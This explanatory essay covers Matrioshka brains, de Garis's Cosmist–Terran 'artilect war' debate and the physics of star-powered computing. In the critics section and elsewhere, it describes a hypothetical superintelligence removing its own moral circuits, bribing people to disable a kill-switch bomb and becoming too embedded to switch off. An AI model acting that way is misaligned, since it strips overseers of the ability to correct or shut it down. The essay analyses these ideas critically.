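# Matrioshka brains and the Cosmist versus Terran debate: should a self-improving superintelligence be built?

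## What is a Matrioshka brain, and what do Cosmists and Terrans disagree about?

Cosmists and Terrans disagree about whether anyone should build a machine that improves itself, comes to far exceed human intelligence, and might one day turn planets into computers. Cosmists would build it even at the risk of human extinction, while Terrans would forbid it because of that risk. Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who tried to build artificial brains, named the two camps in a paper he wrote in 1989, and he predicted a war between them. Robert Bradbury, an American computer scientist, came up with the Matrioshka brain, a hypothetical computer that would surround a star and run on its light. Nobody knows how to build one, but it is near the upper end of what a Cosmist's machine could become within one solar system.

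### The machine and its scale

A superintelligence is a machine, or a system of machines, far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. In the usual account, one might arise through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better still. Neither term implies a particular size, and a superintelligence might fit inside a data centre.

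Computronium is matter arranged to compute as well as physics allows. A Dyson swarm is a very large number of orbiting collectors that capture much of a star's light. A Matrioshka brain combines the two in a set of nested Dyson swarms that compute. The innermost swarm absorbs light directly from the star, computes at a high temperature and radiates heat outward. Each swarm farther out runs at a lower temperature on the waste heat of the one inside it, until the outermost gives off heat too faint to be worth catching. The name comes from the Russian wooden dolls that fit one inside another.

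A Matrioshka brain would run on the Sun's entire energy output. If that output filled an Olympic swimming pool, the sunlight that reaches the Earth, which powers nearly all weather and nearly all life, would come to about a quarter of a teaspoon.

### From Dyson's biosphere to the Matrioshka brain

The idea of enclosing a star began as a way to look for aliens. In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), the physicist Freeman Dyson reasoned that the supply of matter and energy ultimately limits a technical civilisation's growth. In our solar system, the accessible limits would be roughly the mass of Jupiter and the total output of the Sun. Dyson calculated that at a growth rate of 1 percent a year, population and industry would expand a trillionfold in about 3,000 years. Any civilisation that astronomers might detect would probably be millions of years old, so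 it would long since have surrounded its star with an "artificial biosphere". The star would look dark from outside, but its energy would still escape as infrared radiation that a telescope could detect.

Dyson took the idea from Olaf Stapledon's novel *Star Maker* (1937), and he said he was not predicting this future for our own solar system. His biosphere contained machinery, but it was a place for living things rather than a computer.

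Dyson's paper speaks of "a spherical shell revolving around the sun", and many readers imagined a solid ball around the star. Dyson soon explained, in a reply to letters in the journal *Science*, that he meant a loose swarm of objects on independent orbits. In *A minor point on the history of Matrioshka Brains*, Bradbury (2004) blamed readers for misreading Dyson and said he never described a sphere, which is a little unfair given Dyson's original wording.

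The step from habitat to computer came much later, among the Extropians, a largely American group who hoped that technology would remove the ordinary limits on human life and intelligence. On their electronic mailing list, they argued about subjects including the "Jupiter brain", a computer the size of a planet. Bradbury credited the idea "most probably" to Perry Metzger, a member of the list, and Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, thought Metzger had probably coined the term too.

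Anders Sandberg's paper surveys what physics permits in very large computers and shows the trade-off that separates the two designs. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a fast computer should be compact, but a compact computer is hard to cool. Spreading the machine out makes cooling easier but lengthens every delay. Light takes about half a second to cross a body as wide as Jupiter and nearly 17 minutes to cross the Earth's orbit.

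Bradbury, who had been working on the problem since about 1997, favored spreading the computing material out, and he announced this result to the Extropians in July 1999. *M-Brains trump J-Brains* (Bradbury, 1999) called the Jupiter brain obsolete because an object of that size could not absorb a star's full power without melting, and if it were nearly solid, most of its energy would go into pumping coolant. Nested layers avoid both problems. Bradbury estimated that a single layer of computronium would use about 30 percent of the star's energy, whereas the nested design might use 80 to 90 percent, enough for at least a thousand trillion times the thinking capacity of the whole human population. Each layer would be made of a different material suited to its temperature, which would also make better use of the mix of elements in a solar system.

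Bradbury's idea drew on nanotechnology and microbiology. In nanotechnology, Richard Feynman and Eric Drexler had asked how small a working machine can be. In microbiology, which Bradbury had studied, one organism often lives on what another gives off. He had read that an idea needs a good name to catch on, as "black hole" had, and chose "Matrioshka brain" with that in mind.

The Matrioshka brain was never a finished engineering proposal. In December 1999, Bradbury told a reader on the list that his longer paper about it was more a collection of notes than an organised presentation. He agreed in the same message that a larger brain thinks more slowly and that growth brings diminishing returns. In July he had already conceded that a Jupiter brain might be quicker on some problems. His claim for the Matrioshka brain was about total capacity, which is easy to forget when people call the design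 "optimal".

### From ultraintelligent machines to artilects

The idea of a self-improving superintelligence has a separate history, which concerns the machine's intelligence much more than its size. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking team, wrote in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

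That proviso is very important. Later writers called the intelligence explosion the "singularity". Some were excited by the idea, while others, including Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, took it as a warning. Their institute existed to lower the chance that an intelligence explosion would end in catastrophe.

In his book *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, which would inherit the future much as children do. He welcomed this prospect. But the best robots of the period cost as much as a house and had about the intelligence of an insect, according to *Bodies, Robots, Minds*, an essay from the same university.

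De Garis shared Moravec's expectations about the machines but worried far more about the people. In *What If AI Succeeds?* (De Garis, 1989), he predicted that computers would have as many artificial neurons as the brain within one human generation, and that people would know how to use them in brainlike ways within two. He expected twenty-first-century politics to center on whether humans or machines would be the dominant species, and he called for a world conference on the question. He used the word "artilect", short for "artificial intellect", for a machine vastly more intelligent than humans.

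De Garis named the camps the following year, in *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990). He called one side Cosmists because he thought advanced artilects would soon find the Earth provincial and leave for the cosmos. He called the other side "Terras", later Terrans, because they wanted humans to stay dominant on this planet and their outlook was terrestrial.

That paper also narrowed the question. De Garis accepted that engineers would build intelligent, entirely obedient machines, but he did not count them as artilects. He worried about a machine that could experiment on its own structure, keep the changes that worked, and so become something its makers could not understand or predict. Good had made docility a condition, whereas de Garis excluded docile machines by definition. Someone who believes that a superintelligence can stay obedient through any amount of self-modification therefore rejects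 his premise, and might favour building one without being a Cosmist in any meaningful sense.

### Where the two ideas met

Both ideas were discussed on the Extropians' mailing list. In *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, the cryptographer Hal Finney (1997) told the list about an interview de Garis had given to *Wired* and compared his scenario with Moravec's. Moravec and de Garis both expected the machines to end up in space, but Moravec foresaw a period of calm in which they left the Earth alone, while de Garis foresaw Terrans pursuing the Cosmists into space to destroy them. Finney was not alarmed, noting that de Garis was still working on a brain of a million artificial neurons and had some way to go.

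Less than two years later, Bradbury announced the Matrioshka brain on the same list. The timing is only weak evidence of a connection, because neither his message nor Finney's mentions the idea in the other. De Garis himself imagined smaller machines, artilects the size of asteroids.

The idea of a Matrioshka brain adds another danger to the debate. For de Garis, the main danger is that artilects come to regard people as pests, as people regard mosquitoes. But a machine that kept growing towards Bradbury's design would need the material of planets, which could include the Earth, so people could lose their home even if the machine bore them no ill will.

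### The three camps and the three Cosmisms

By the 2000s de Garis had added a third group and settled his definitions. De Garis, in *The Artilect War*, a conference paper of 2008, set them out as follows:

- A Cosmist is in favour of building artilects.
- A Terran is opposed to building them.
- A Cyborg wants to become an artilect by adding artificial components to their own brain.

The meaning of "Cosmist" changed slightly after 1990, from someone who would let artilects evolve as they wished once they existed to someone who thinks they should be built. De Garis (2001), in a draft of the book *The Artilect War*, insisted that nobody can be certain how artilects would treat people, so anyone who favours building them has accepted the risk of extinction, though the definition doesn't mention this. The draft was less definite about the Cyborgs, who might be a third party or simply a branch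 of the Cosmists.

The word "Cosmism" predates this debate, and two other uses of it cause confusion. De Garis derived his term from "cosmos" and presented Cosmism as a new ideology of his own, a kind of religion for scientists that values building godlike machines above the survival of one species on one planet.

Russian Cosmism goes back to Nikolai Fedorov, a Moscow librarian and philosopher who died in 1903. Fedorov taught that humanity's common task is to conquer death and use science to bring every earlier generation back to life. Settling other worlds would give the resurrected somewhere to live. De Garis's Cosmists hold nearly the opposite position, since they would risk everyone now alive for the sake of something that is not human.

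Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, borrowed the name "Cosmist" from the Russians for *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), which sets out a practical philosophy that values joy, growth and choice. He hopes that people will merge with their technology, build thinking machines and spread to the stars. Because he wants artilects, he is a Cosmist by de Garis's definition. But de Garis would call much of his programme Cyborg, and Goertzel doesn't ask people to treat their own extinction as a minor matter. In arguments about artilects, "Cosmist" nearly always has de Garis's meaning.

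### Four questions that people run together

De Garis liked to sum up the dispute with the slogan "Do we build gods, or do we build our potential exterminators?" This is somewhat misleading, because a machine could be both, and a Cosmist is someone who would build it knowing that. The slogan also combines at least four questions, and answering one does not settle the others.

One question is whether a Matrioshka brain is possible. That depends partly on physics and engineering, which determine how much a computer around a star could do and whether anyone could take planets apart to build it. It also depends on whether AI could improve itself far enough to try. The answers to these questions can differ. Even if Bradbury's figures were too high by a factor of a million, or if no Matrioshka brain could ever work, the Terrans would still have a case, since a superintelligence in a few warehouses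 might be dangerous enough.

Whether such a machine would kill us is a separate question, and the answer depends on its goals, what it needs, and whether people can control it. De Garis talked about extermination, but he argued only that nobody could rule it out, which does not show that it is likely.

People who discuss "the" superintelligence tend to assume there would be only one, free to use the solar system as it liked. Several rival machines might restrain one another, strike a bargain, or fight over the same planets with people caught in between.

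The last question is whether building it would be good, which physics can't answer. Two people might agree that artilects would probably wipe out humanity and still disagree about whether to build them, because one thinks that creating a greater mind would justify the loss. Even those who favor building might have very different reasons. Good wanted his machine so that humans would survive, while the Cosmist accepts that they might not. It helps to take the four questions in this order because the facts about matter, energy and machines may rule out some of these futures before anyone has to decide how good they would be.

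## What did Hugo de Garis argue in The Artilect War?

In *The Artilect War* (2005), de Garis argued that once people can build artilects, they will disagree over whether to do so, and that the disagreement will probably lead to a war that kills billions. The war would be between humans and could break out before anyone had finished an advanced artilect, so the survivors might never learn whether artilects would have harmed them.

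### From smaller transistors to a world war

The argument starts with hardware. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore noticed in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year or two. In the 2008 paper, de Garis extended this trend to about 2020, when he expected one atom to hold one bit, and concluded that an artilect could process information trillions of trillions of times faster than a brain. He thought intelligence required more than speed. He expected molecule-sized robots to explore the brain, neuroscientists to work out how it thinks, and engineers to copy the result. He argued that this was possible because molecules already assemble into an intelligent being every time a baby develops.

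In de Garis's scenario, commerce drives the next stage. Households buy robots that clean, teach and keep people company, and replace them every few years with smarter ones. The world economy comes to depend on the industry. Owners notice that the gap between themselves and their machines is closing, and they start asking how smart the machines should get. De Garis expected this question of "species dominance" to take over politics, much as the question of who should own capital did in the last century.

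The 2001 draft describes how this could lead to war. In de Garis's scenario, some disaster turns the public against the machines, such as a household robot poisoning its owners or soldier robots running out of control. The United Nations tries to ban artilects above a safe level of intelligence. Countries that depend on the industry, perhaps Japan, resist for a while, but eventually every government adopts the Terran position. Cosmists lose their jobs, and the authorities spy on their homes. A few hundred of them therefore found a colony on an asteroid, posing as a mining company or even a religious order, and work there on artilects and on weapons to protect themselves. When the Terrans find out, they threaten to destroy the colony, the colonists threaten the Earth in return, and the standoff leads to war.

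De Garis said that the later steps were speculation and invited readers to think of better ones. His 2008 version has a different ending, in which Terrans seize a world government and begin killing Cosmists and Cyborgs worldwide. He didn't think the details mattered much, because many routes would lead to a major war with late twenty-first-century weapons. But having many possible routes to war does not make war likely, because each route has many steps and people could stop at most of them.

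Danaylov (2012), in *Hugo de Garis on AI*, reported that de Garis expected the debate to be mainstream by 2014, helped by a Hollywood film on which he was a consultant. De Garis expected the war itself in the second half of the century.

### The case he gave each camp

De Garis ranked the "big picture" first among the Cosmist arguments. A human life lasts about 80 years, on one planet, in a universe that is billions of years old and contains a trillion trillion stars. An artilect could live forever, travel through that universe and understand far more of it than people can. He also argued that Cosmism would give people who cannot believe in traditional gods something to feel religious awe for, and the satisfaction of building gods of their own. He listed the big picture, the scientific religion and the building of gods as separate arguments, but all three depend on the value judgement that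 a vastly greater mind matters more than we do.

His remaining Cosmist arguments concern why people will build artilects. He wrote that curiosity is in our genes, so people will build them for the same reason that Edmund Hillary climbed Everest, and that people in a rich and peaceful world will be bored enough to want the challenge. Economic momentum will make the industry hard to stop once millions of people earn their living from it. Military momentum will be stronger still, because neither the United States nor China could let the other get ahead in intelligent weapons. De Garis expected public protest to push this research into secret laboratories, which might come to prefer Cosmist recruits.

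The two momentum arguments give reasons to expect artilects rather than to want them. A Terran could accept the argument about military momentum and find it alarming. De Garis partly acknowledged this when he called the two arguments "passive", since the momentum would have its effect whether or not any Cosmist argued from it.

The main Terran argument is self-defence. Nobody can calculate the chance that artilects would exterminate us, so the Terrans will accept no risk at all, which means never building one. They will also call the Cosmists selfish for risking the lives of people who never agreed to it. Moving the experiment to a distant colony would not help, since an artilect that killed its makers could still come back to Earth.

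De Garis admitted that the "fear of difference" is a less rational argument. He thought people had evolved to fear the suddenly unfamiliar, and he asked readers to imagine a mother who adds a grain of artilect material to her baby's brain. The child would spend about a trillionth of its mental capacity on human thoughts. De Garis expected most parents to recoil. He had the Terrans argue that the fear counts even if it is unfounded, because billions of frightened people lead worse lives. Taken alone, that argument would justify banning almost anything new, but it helps explain why he expected the dispute to become so bitter.

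The Terrans' most technical argument is that artilects would be too complex for anyone to predict. This argument depends on how de Garis thought engineers would have to build them.

Cyborgs have a simpler motive: they want to become gods themselves rather than watch. They can also argue that their approach would keep the peace, since no Terrans would be left to object if everyone became an artilect. De Garis called this naive because it would work only if all of humanity changed at the same rate. A few cubic millimetres of atomic-scale circuitry would outperform the brain around it by so much that Terrans would see only "an artilect in human disguise", and they would be more afraid because they could not tell Cyborgs from people at a distance. He also doubted that the Cyborgs would get what they wanted. If he grew into an artilect the size of an asteroid, his old self would be overwhelmed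 by the new one, so he might as well build the artilect from scratch and treat it as his child.

### Which side he took

De Garis was a Cosmist, though an unhappy one. He stated his view most bluntly in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (de Garis, 2001), which appeared on a website run by the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. He wrote that human extinction would be a smaller tragedy than artilects never being built, and that one true artilect would be "worth" a trillion trillion trillion people. He conceded that this sounds monstrous, and that in human terms it is.

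De Garis defended building artilects with a story about a powerful alien who visits the Earth three billion years ago and alters the bacteria so that they can never evolve into larger creatures. As a result, there will be no plants, no people and no Beethoven. Most readers will feel that something has gone badly wrong, even though the rise of larger creatures was very bad for bacteria. De Garis wanted them to feel the same about a world without artilects. The story shows that we are glad to exist, but it doesn't show that we should agree to be replaced, because bacteria, unlike us, have no hopes or attachments to lose, as far as anyone knows.

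De Garis had strong reservations about Cosmism. According to him, he was undecided for about ten years and chose a side only after friends called him a hypocrite for asking everyone else to choose. The Nazis had gassed his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, and he had a recurring nightmare in which artilects killed his own descendants. He wrote, "So publicly I'm Terran," but said he was privately a Cosmist and wanted humanity to have the chance to stop people like him.

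Meanwhile, de Garis went on building artificial brains. He thought that machines near the human level were decades away, and that until then their cruder predecessors would do much boring and dangerous work. He also asked himself whether he would continue if he were certain that billions of people would die as a result. He answered that his "cold Cosmist side" would push ahead, but that the idea was also "totally repulsive", and he did not resolve the conflict.

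### Why each side would want to strike first

Timing is the most important part of de Garis's argument for predicting war. He gave the Terrans at least an even chance of beating the Cosmists, who are only human, but no chance against advanced artilects. The Terrans must therefore act before the artilects exist. The Cosmists can follow this reasoning too, so they arm themselves. The Terrans then see those weapons as proof of hostile intent and as a reason to attack before the Cosmists get any stronger. This is a problem of pre-emption, in which a group that would prefer peace attacks because it expects to be worse off if it waits.

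Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on what the Terrans expect from the attack. Suppose they care only about people now alive. A first strike is then worth its cost if

deaths from the strike < reduction in the chance of extinction × world population.

With a population of 8 billion, a purge that killed 4 million Cosmists would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.05 percentage points. But if the Cosmists fought back and the war killed 4 billion people, the purge would have to cut that chance by more than 50 points. De Garis never claimed that the danger was that large. He told one correspondent that the chance of extermination "may be remote" but that nobody could exclude it.

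So Terrans who believed de Garis's forecast of the war would have a poor reason to start it, unless they put enormous weight on future generations. A strike would appeal to people who expected it to be quick. De Garis partly recognized this, remarking that humanity might almost kill itself off to avoid the risk of artilects doing so. He still thought humanity was more likely to survive a war among humans than an attack by artilects.

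The first-strike argument also depends on how quickly machine intelligence develops. De Garis used the term "climbing time" for the period between the first signs of real intelligence in machines and its explosive growth. If it lasted less than about five years, he thought, the camps would have no time to form and there would be no artilect war, although the artilects might still fight humans. If it lasted many decades, the Terrans would have less reason to hurry. He guessed that it would last ten years or much longer, starting no earlier than about 2030, because he assumed that brain builders would have to wait for advances in neuroscience. A reader had argued in a letter that machines might improve too fast for any debate to take place, and de Garis said that no other objection had made him think so hard.

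De Garis also assumed that no agreement could hold. In 1990, he reasoned that no world state would exist in time to enforce a ban, and that armies would keep building for fear of the other side. By 2001, his scenario had every government agreeing to a ban, and by 2008 he thought a world government likely by mid-century. In these later versions, the difficulty is enforcing the ban. If nanotechnology let someone build an artilect in a basement, only a police state could stop it. But if an artilect needed an enormous factory that inspectors could find, a ban might work without anyone killing the Cosmists. The case for war therefore depends on a technical guess about how small and cheap the equipment would be.

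De Garis also left little room for neutrality, because humanity must either build artilects or not. Yet he expected most people to be drawn to both sides, with opinion spread smoothly between the extremes. Such a public might prefer delay, inspections or a limit on how intelligent machines may become. His prediction of war therefore requires people in the middle to pick a side or lose all influence, which he expected to happen mostly through fear.

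Finally, the strike has to achieve something, and de Garis doubted that it would. He wrote that even if the Terrans won, a hidden minority would hold on to the Cosmist goal and try again, and that the Cosmists would succeed after several rounds. In that case, the Terrans would have killed millions of people only to delay the building of artilects.

### The gigadeath curve and the lecture votes

De Garis used the word "gigadeath" for a war that kills billions, a figure he got by extrapolating from the death tolls of earlier wars. His 2008 graph shows 1 million deaths for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War, 50 to 100 million for the Second, and then billions for the artilect war.

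De Garis's arithmetic is roughly right. If war deaths grew exponentially from 1815 to 1945 and continued at the same rate, a major war in 2085 would kill about 3 billion people, assuming the Second World War killed 50 million. If it killed 100 million, the projection rises to about 14 billion, more people than the Earth is likely to hold. An estimate that changes this much with one uncertain number is not worth much. De Garis also chose his wars to fit the curve. China's Taiping Rebellion killed around 20 million people in the middle of the nineteenth century, far more than his curve predicts, and no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War, even though weapons have become much more destructive.

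A war with such weapons could kill billions, but the graph doesn't show how likely that war is. De Garis offered gigadeath as the typical toll of a major war late in this century, which assumes that such a war will happen.

His evidence that opinion would split evenly came from audience votes he held at the end of his lectures. In the 2008 version, the question was whether humanity should build artilects "despite the risk that they might decide... to wipe out humanity". He had expected about 10 percent to vote Cosmist, but the result was usually close to even and never far beyond 60 to 40 either way. At first, de Garis suspected that people were voting more or less at random because the ideas were new to them. He rewrote his talks to stress the horrors of gigadeath and the Terran case, but the votes stayed near the middle.

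The show of hands suggests that more than a handful of eccentrics could hold Cosmist views. But people who attend a brain builder's talk about godlike machines are not a representative sample of the public, and they had just heard both cases from de Garis, who admitted choosing the camps' names to favour the Cosmists. Raising a hand for one side also doesn't show that someone would join a war over it. A few listeners did tell de Garis that he deserved to die if he continued, and he replied that they were among the first Terrans.

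De Garis eventually concluded that the votes reflected a division within each person, since only a minority were clearly in one camp. If so, the votes are weak evidence that there will be a war. He thought an even split would make the conflict more bitter, but people who can see both sides are usually harder to recruit. He did not expect the split to last either, guessing that fear would lead most people to side with the Terrans once the threat was real.

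### Does unpredictability carry over to modern AI?

The Terrans' argument about complexity came from de Garis's own laboratory work. He made neural circuits by a method he called evolutionary engineering. A program produced many variants of a circuit, tested them, kept those with the best scores, altered them at random and repeated the cycle. He usually didn't try to find out how the selected circuits worked. He thought a patient person might trace a single circuit step by step, but that this would not help them design the next one or predict what thousands of circuits would do together. Since the brain has about a quadrillion connections, he believed that evolutionary engineering was the only way to build an artilect.

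This is also why he dismissed Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people. As it evolved, an artilect might lose any moral circuits its makers had given it, and a clever enough one could remove them itself.

Engineers now train the leading AI systems by a different method, gradient descent. A program measures a network's error, calculates how a small change to each connection would affect that error, and adjusts all the connections to reduce it. De Garis's worry still partly applies, because gradient descent also rewards a good score regardless of how the network achieves it. A network can therefore pass every test and still behave badly in a situation that nobody tested. Its makers do not design its inner workings and only partly understand them.

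The argument about random mutation applies much less well to networks trained by gradient descent, which moves in a calculated direction. A network's connections normally stay fixed after training until someone trains it again. Researchers can also record all of its internal activity and run it on the same input as often as they like, which is a great advantage over studying a brain. An AI that redesigned itself could bring the problem back, but this would result from the redesign rather than from its original training.

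De Garis also moved too quickly from "nobody understands how it works" to "nobody can predict what it will do". Dog breeders have never understood a dog's brain, yet they can predict which breeds are safe around children. He accepted that brain builders could learn from experience in this way, and that factories could test early artilects. His Terrans reply that testing may be dangerous once the machine is as clever as its testers. That worry is reasonable, but it applies to a powerful machine however its makers built it.

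### What his critics said

De Garis answered many of his critics in the 2001 draft. One reader pointed out that humans had evolved beyond apes without wanting to exterminate them. De Garis told him to look at how we treat cows and pigs. Another suggested putting a bomb in every artilect. De Garis replied that a clever machine would want the bomb gone and might offer someone a cure for cancer in return for removing it. He argued that a network of artilects would be even harder to switch off, because by then millions of people would depend on it for their living. When a programmer proposed keeping machines away from weapons, de Garis again replied that a machine could bribe people, and added that one with almost no access to the world would hardly be worth building.

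De Garis had more trouble answering a reader who asked why people should not build useful machines and stop just short of the artilect. He appealed to the "religious pull" of creating godlike beings. That explains why some Cosmists would refuse to stop, but it doesn't show that everyone else would be unable to stop them.

Kurzweil was more hopeful about the enterprise. He and de Garis discussed it in the BBC television programme *Human V2.0*, and de Garis afterwards described Kurzweil as the optimist and himself as the pessimist. Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines, which is essentially the Cyborg position. They therefore disagree largely about whether enough people would want to merge, and soon enough, that no one would be left to fight.

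According to Finney, Moravec's period of calm, with the machines away in space, would last only while they developed their skills. De Garis found the idea of machines leaving harder to dismiss than most. In one of his eight ways to avoid catastrophe, the Cosmists escape into deep space and build artilects that then leave the solar system. He wrote that this "might just be the one that happens", but he still thought it unlikely, because the Terrans would have billions of brains to draw on and would eventually build something fast enough to catch the Cosmists.

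## How much could a computer built around a star compute?

A computer that caught all of the Sun's light at the Earth's distance could carry out about 10^47 elementary operations a second, if it wasted no more energy than the laws of physics require. That is roughly the capacity of 10^31 human brains. The figure follows from formulas in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (Wright, 2023). The formulas also imply that a Matrioshka brain's nested layers would not increase this total.

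### Why Bradbury wanted layers

A computer turns all the energy it uses into heat, and it melts if it can't shed that heat. This was Bradbury's main objection to the Jupiter brain. To shed the Sun's whole output, a machine with Jupiter's surface area would have to glow at about 18,000 kelvins (K, degrees above absolute zero), three times the temperature of the Sun's surface.

Running it on less power only partly solves the problem, because heat from the interior still has to reach the surface. Bradbury had in mind Drexler's designs for mechanical computers with molecule-sized parts. Drexler estimated that a cubic metre of this machinery running at a billion cycles a second would give off 10^12 watts, around a third of the world's average electricity use. According to a formula from Sandberg, a solid ball of it that cooled only by radiating heat at 1,000 K could be no wider than a third of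 a micrometre. Coolant helps in a small machine, but pumping it takes energy. Bradbury estimated that a computer of one cubic centimetre would use tens of percent of its power to circulate coolant, and a planet-sized one would use more than 99.999 percent.

He therefore spread the computer out, and in *Reversible computing & MBrains* (Bradbury, 1999) he placed each of the nested layers as close to the star as its materials could stand, to keep signal delays short. Heat-resistant materials such as titanium carbide would suit the inner layers, and superconductors the outermost. A colder surface radiates much less per square metre, so the outer layers would need enormous radiators, and the last would be only slightly warmer than the 2.7 K background radiation that fills space. Bradbury thought the processors would probably weigh very little compared with the radiators and coolant, and said this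 part of the design still needed working out.

### The Landauer limit

A computer erases information whenever it overwrites a memory cell or combines two inputs into one output. In 1961, Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing information releases a minimum amount of heat. A cell that could hold either a 0 or a 1 before an erasure always holds a 0 afterwards, so the number of states it could be in halves. This lowers the cell's entropy, a measure of disorder, by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy can't fall, so the computer must add at least that much entropy to its surroundings. At temperature T, this means releasing at least kT ln 2 of heat, which is the Landauer limit.

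At room temperature, the limit is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit. An AI chip of the mid-2020s uses somewhat less than 10^-12 joules per arithmetic operation, more than a hundred million times the limit, although each operation involves many bits.

The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature, so a colder computer can erase more bits with the same energy. At 3 K, erasing a bit takes about a hundredth of the energy it takes at room temperature. Refrigerating the processor doesn't help, because pumping its heat to a warmer radiator takes energy, and even a perfect refrigerator would use up the whole saving. The saving therefore depends on the temperature at which the machine gives off its heat to space. A cold star-powered computer needs a very large radiator, so it has to be far from the star.

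### From starlight to operations a second

To simplify the mathematics, Wright treated the swarm as a thin shell of radius R around a star. A real solid shell would not stay in place. Wright (2020) had shown that the star's gravity would exert no net pull on such a shell, so nothing would keep it centred and a small push could eventually send it into the star.

The first step is to find the shell's temperature. A shell can't store a star's output for long, so it must radiate exactly as much power as it absorbs. A surface at temperature T radiates σT⁴ per square metre, where σ is a constant of nature. If the star has temperature Tₛ and radius Rₛ, then

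4πRₛ²σTₛ⁴ = 4πR²σT⁴, which gives T = Tₛ √(Rₛ/R).

The second step is to count entropy. Sunlight brings some entropy with it, and the shell sends out more, because the same amount of energy carries more entropy at a lower temperature. A perfect computer would fill the whole difference with erased bits. For a star of power L, the number of operations a second is then

r = (4/3) · L/(kT ln 2) · (1 − T/Tₛ).

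The last factor is the Carnot efficiency, the largest share of heat that any engine can turn into useful work between two temperatures. The 4/3 arises because thermal radiation carries a third more entropy than the same energy transferred by contact. Wright explained why this is consistent with Landauer's limit by imagining a radiator that starts cold and warms up as the computer adds heat. The first operations release their heat below the final temperature and so need less energy, which brings the average per operation to three quarters of kT ln 2, the limit at the final temperature.

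Wright also had to deal with heat that the shell's inner surface would radiate back towards the star. He relied on optical circulators, devices that send light entering the first opening out through a second, and light returning through the second out through a third. Nobody has proposed a practical version for a star, and he used them only to show that the limit is physically possible.

For the Sun, L is 3.8 × 10^26 watts and Tₛ is about 5,770 K. A shell at the Earth's distance, 215 times the Sun's radius, has a temperature of 394 K, or 121 °C, which is close to the limit for ordinary silicon chips. The Earth is cooler because it radiates from its whole surface but catches sunlight only on a disc a quarter of that area. The Carnot factor is 0.93, and r is 1.3 × 10^47 operations a second, counting each erased bit as one operation.

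Sandberg had earlier calculated 7.9 × 10^45 for a swarm at the same distance. He said he assumed collectors with 30 percent efficiency, but the power he used was only about 8 percent of the Sun's output. At 30 percent, his answer would be about 3 × 10^46, a quarter of Wright's limit.

Comparing this with a brain requires a guess about how many operations a brain performs each second. De Garis multiplied 100 billion neurons by 10,000 connections each and 10 signals a second, which gives 10^16 operations a second. Moravec, in *Mind Children*, scaled up from the eye's retina and got about 10^13. Estimates up to 10^17 are common, and people who think the chemistry inside each neuron matters give much higher ones. If the figure is between 10^13 and 10^17, the star-powered computer would perform as many operations as 10^34 to 10^30 brains. At de Garis's figure, it would have more than 10^21 brains'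 worth of operations for every person alive. But a machine that performs 10^31 times as many operations as a brain need not be 10^31 times as clever, just as a billion people aren't a billion times as clever as one.

Such a machine would be vast even if it never reached the Landauer limit. If its chips were no better than today's, the Sun would power about 4 × 10^38 arithmetic operations a second, which is trillions of times the capacity of all living human brains by de Garis's figure.

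### Why a bigger shell helps so little

A larger shell is colder, so processing each bit takes less energy, but the gain is small. Far from the star, the rate of computation grows only as the square root of the shell's radius. If the shell's mass is proportional to its area, the rate grows as the fourth root of the mass. Wright found that doubling the mass therefore adds only about 20 percent to the rate. Doubling the rate would take 16 times as much material.

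Wright's two formulas give the following for shells at the distances of four planets:

| Distance from the Sun | Temperature | Operations a second | Area (Earth's distance = 1) | Time for light to cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 633 K | 7.5 × 10^46 | 0.15 | 6 minutes |
| Earth | 394 K | 1.3 × 10^47 | 1 | 17 minutes |
| Jupiter | 173 K | 3.0 × 10^47 | 27 | 1.4 hours |
| Neptune | 72 K | 7.3 × 10^47 | 900 | 8 hours |

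A shell at Neptune's distance from the Sun would take 900 times the material of one at the Earth's distance and do less than six times the computing. Even an infinitely large shell could get no colder than the background radiation, at 2.7 K, so the Sun's output could power at most about 1.5 × 10^49 bit erasures a second.

Wright concluded that builders would stop at a fairly small, hot shell if material were at all hard to obtain. Builders with only enough material for a few collectors should place them as close to the star as the components could survive, because the brighter light there outweighs the better efficiency farther out.

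A real swarm would fall short of these figures because objects on random orbits would often pass in front of one another. Wright calculated that such a swarm computes best at about 70 percent of the distance at which the same material would form a complete shell. At that distance there would be enough collectors to cover the star about twice over, but because they overlap unevenly, about 13 percent of the light would still pass between them. With enough material for a complete shell at the Earth's distance, the swarm would do a little under 30 percent less computing than the shell.

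### What the inner layers add

Wright's main result about Matrioshka brains takes only a few lines of algebra. Suppose there are two shells, an inner one at temperature T₁ and an outer one at T₂. All of the star's power passes through both. If C stands for (4/3)L/(k ln 2), their operations a second are

inner shell: C(1/T₁ − 1/Tₛ)

outer shell: C(1/T₂ − 1/T₁)

total: C(1/T₂ − 1/Tₛ).

The terms with T₁ cancel, so the total equals what the outer shell would have computed alone. The same cancellation happens with any number of shells.

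Wright thought it sensible to build only the outer shell. Bradbury had pictured a more efficient design putting waste heat to use, and the outer shell in Wright's calculation does run on the inner one's waste heat. Without the inner shell, however, it would receive the same energy as fresh sunlight, which can do more useful work. The inner shell only carries out some of the operations earlier, at a higher temperature where each one takes more energy. Every layer also needs its own navigation, collectors and radiators.

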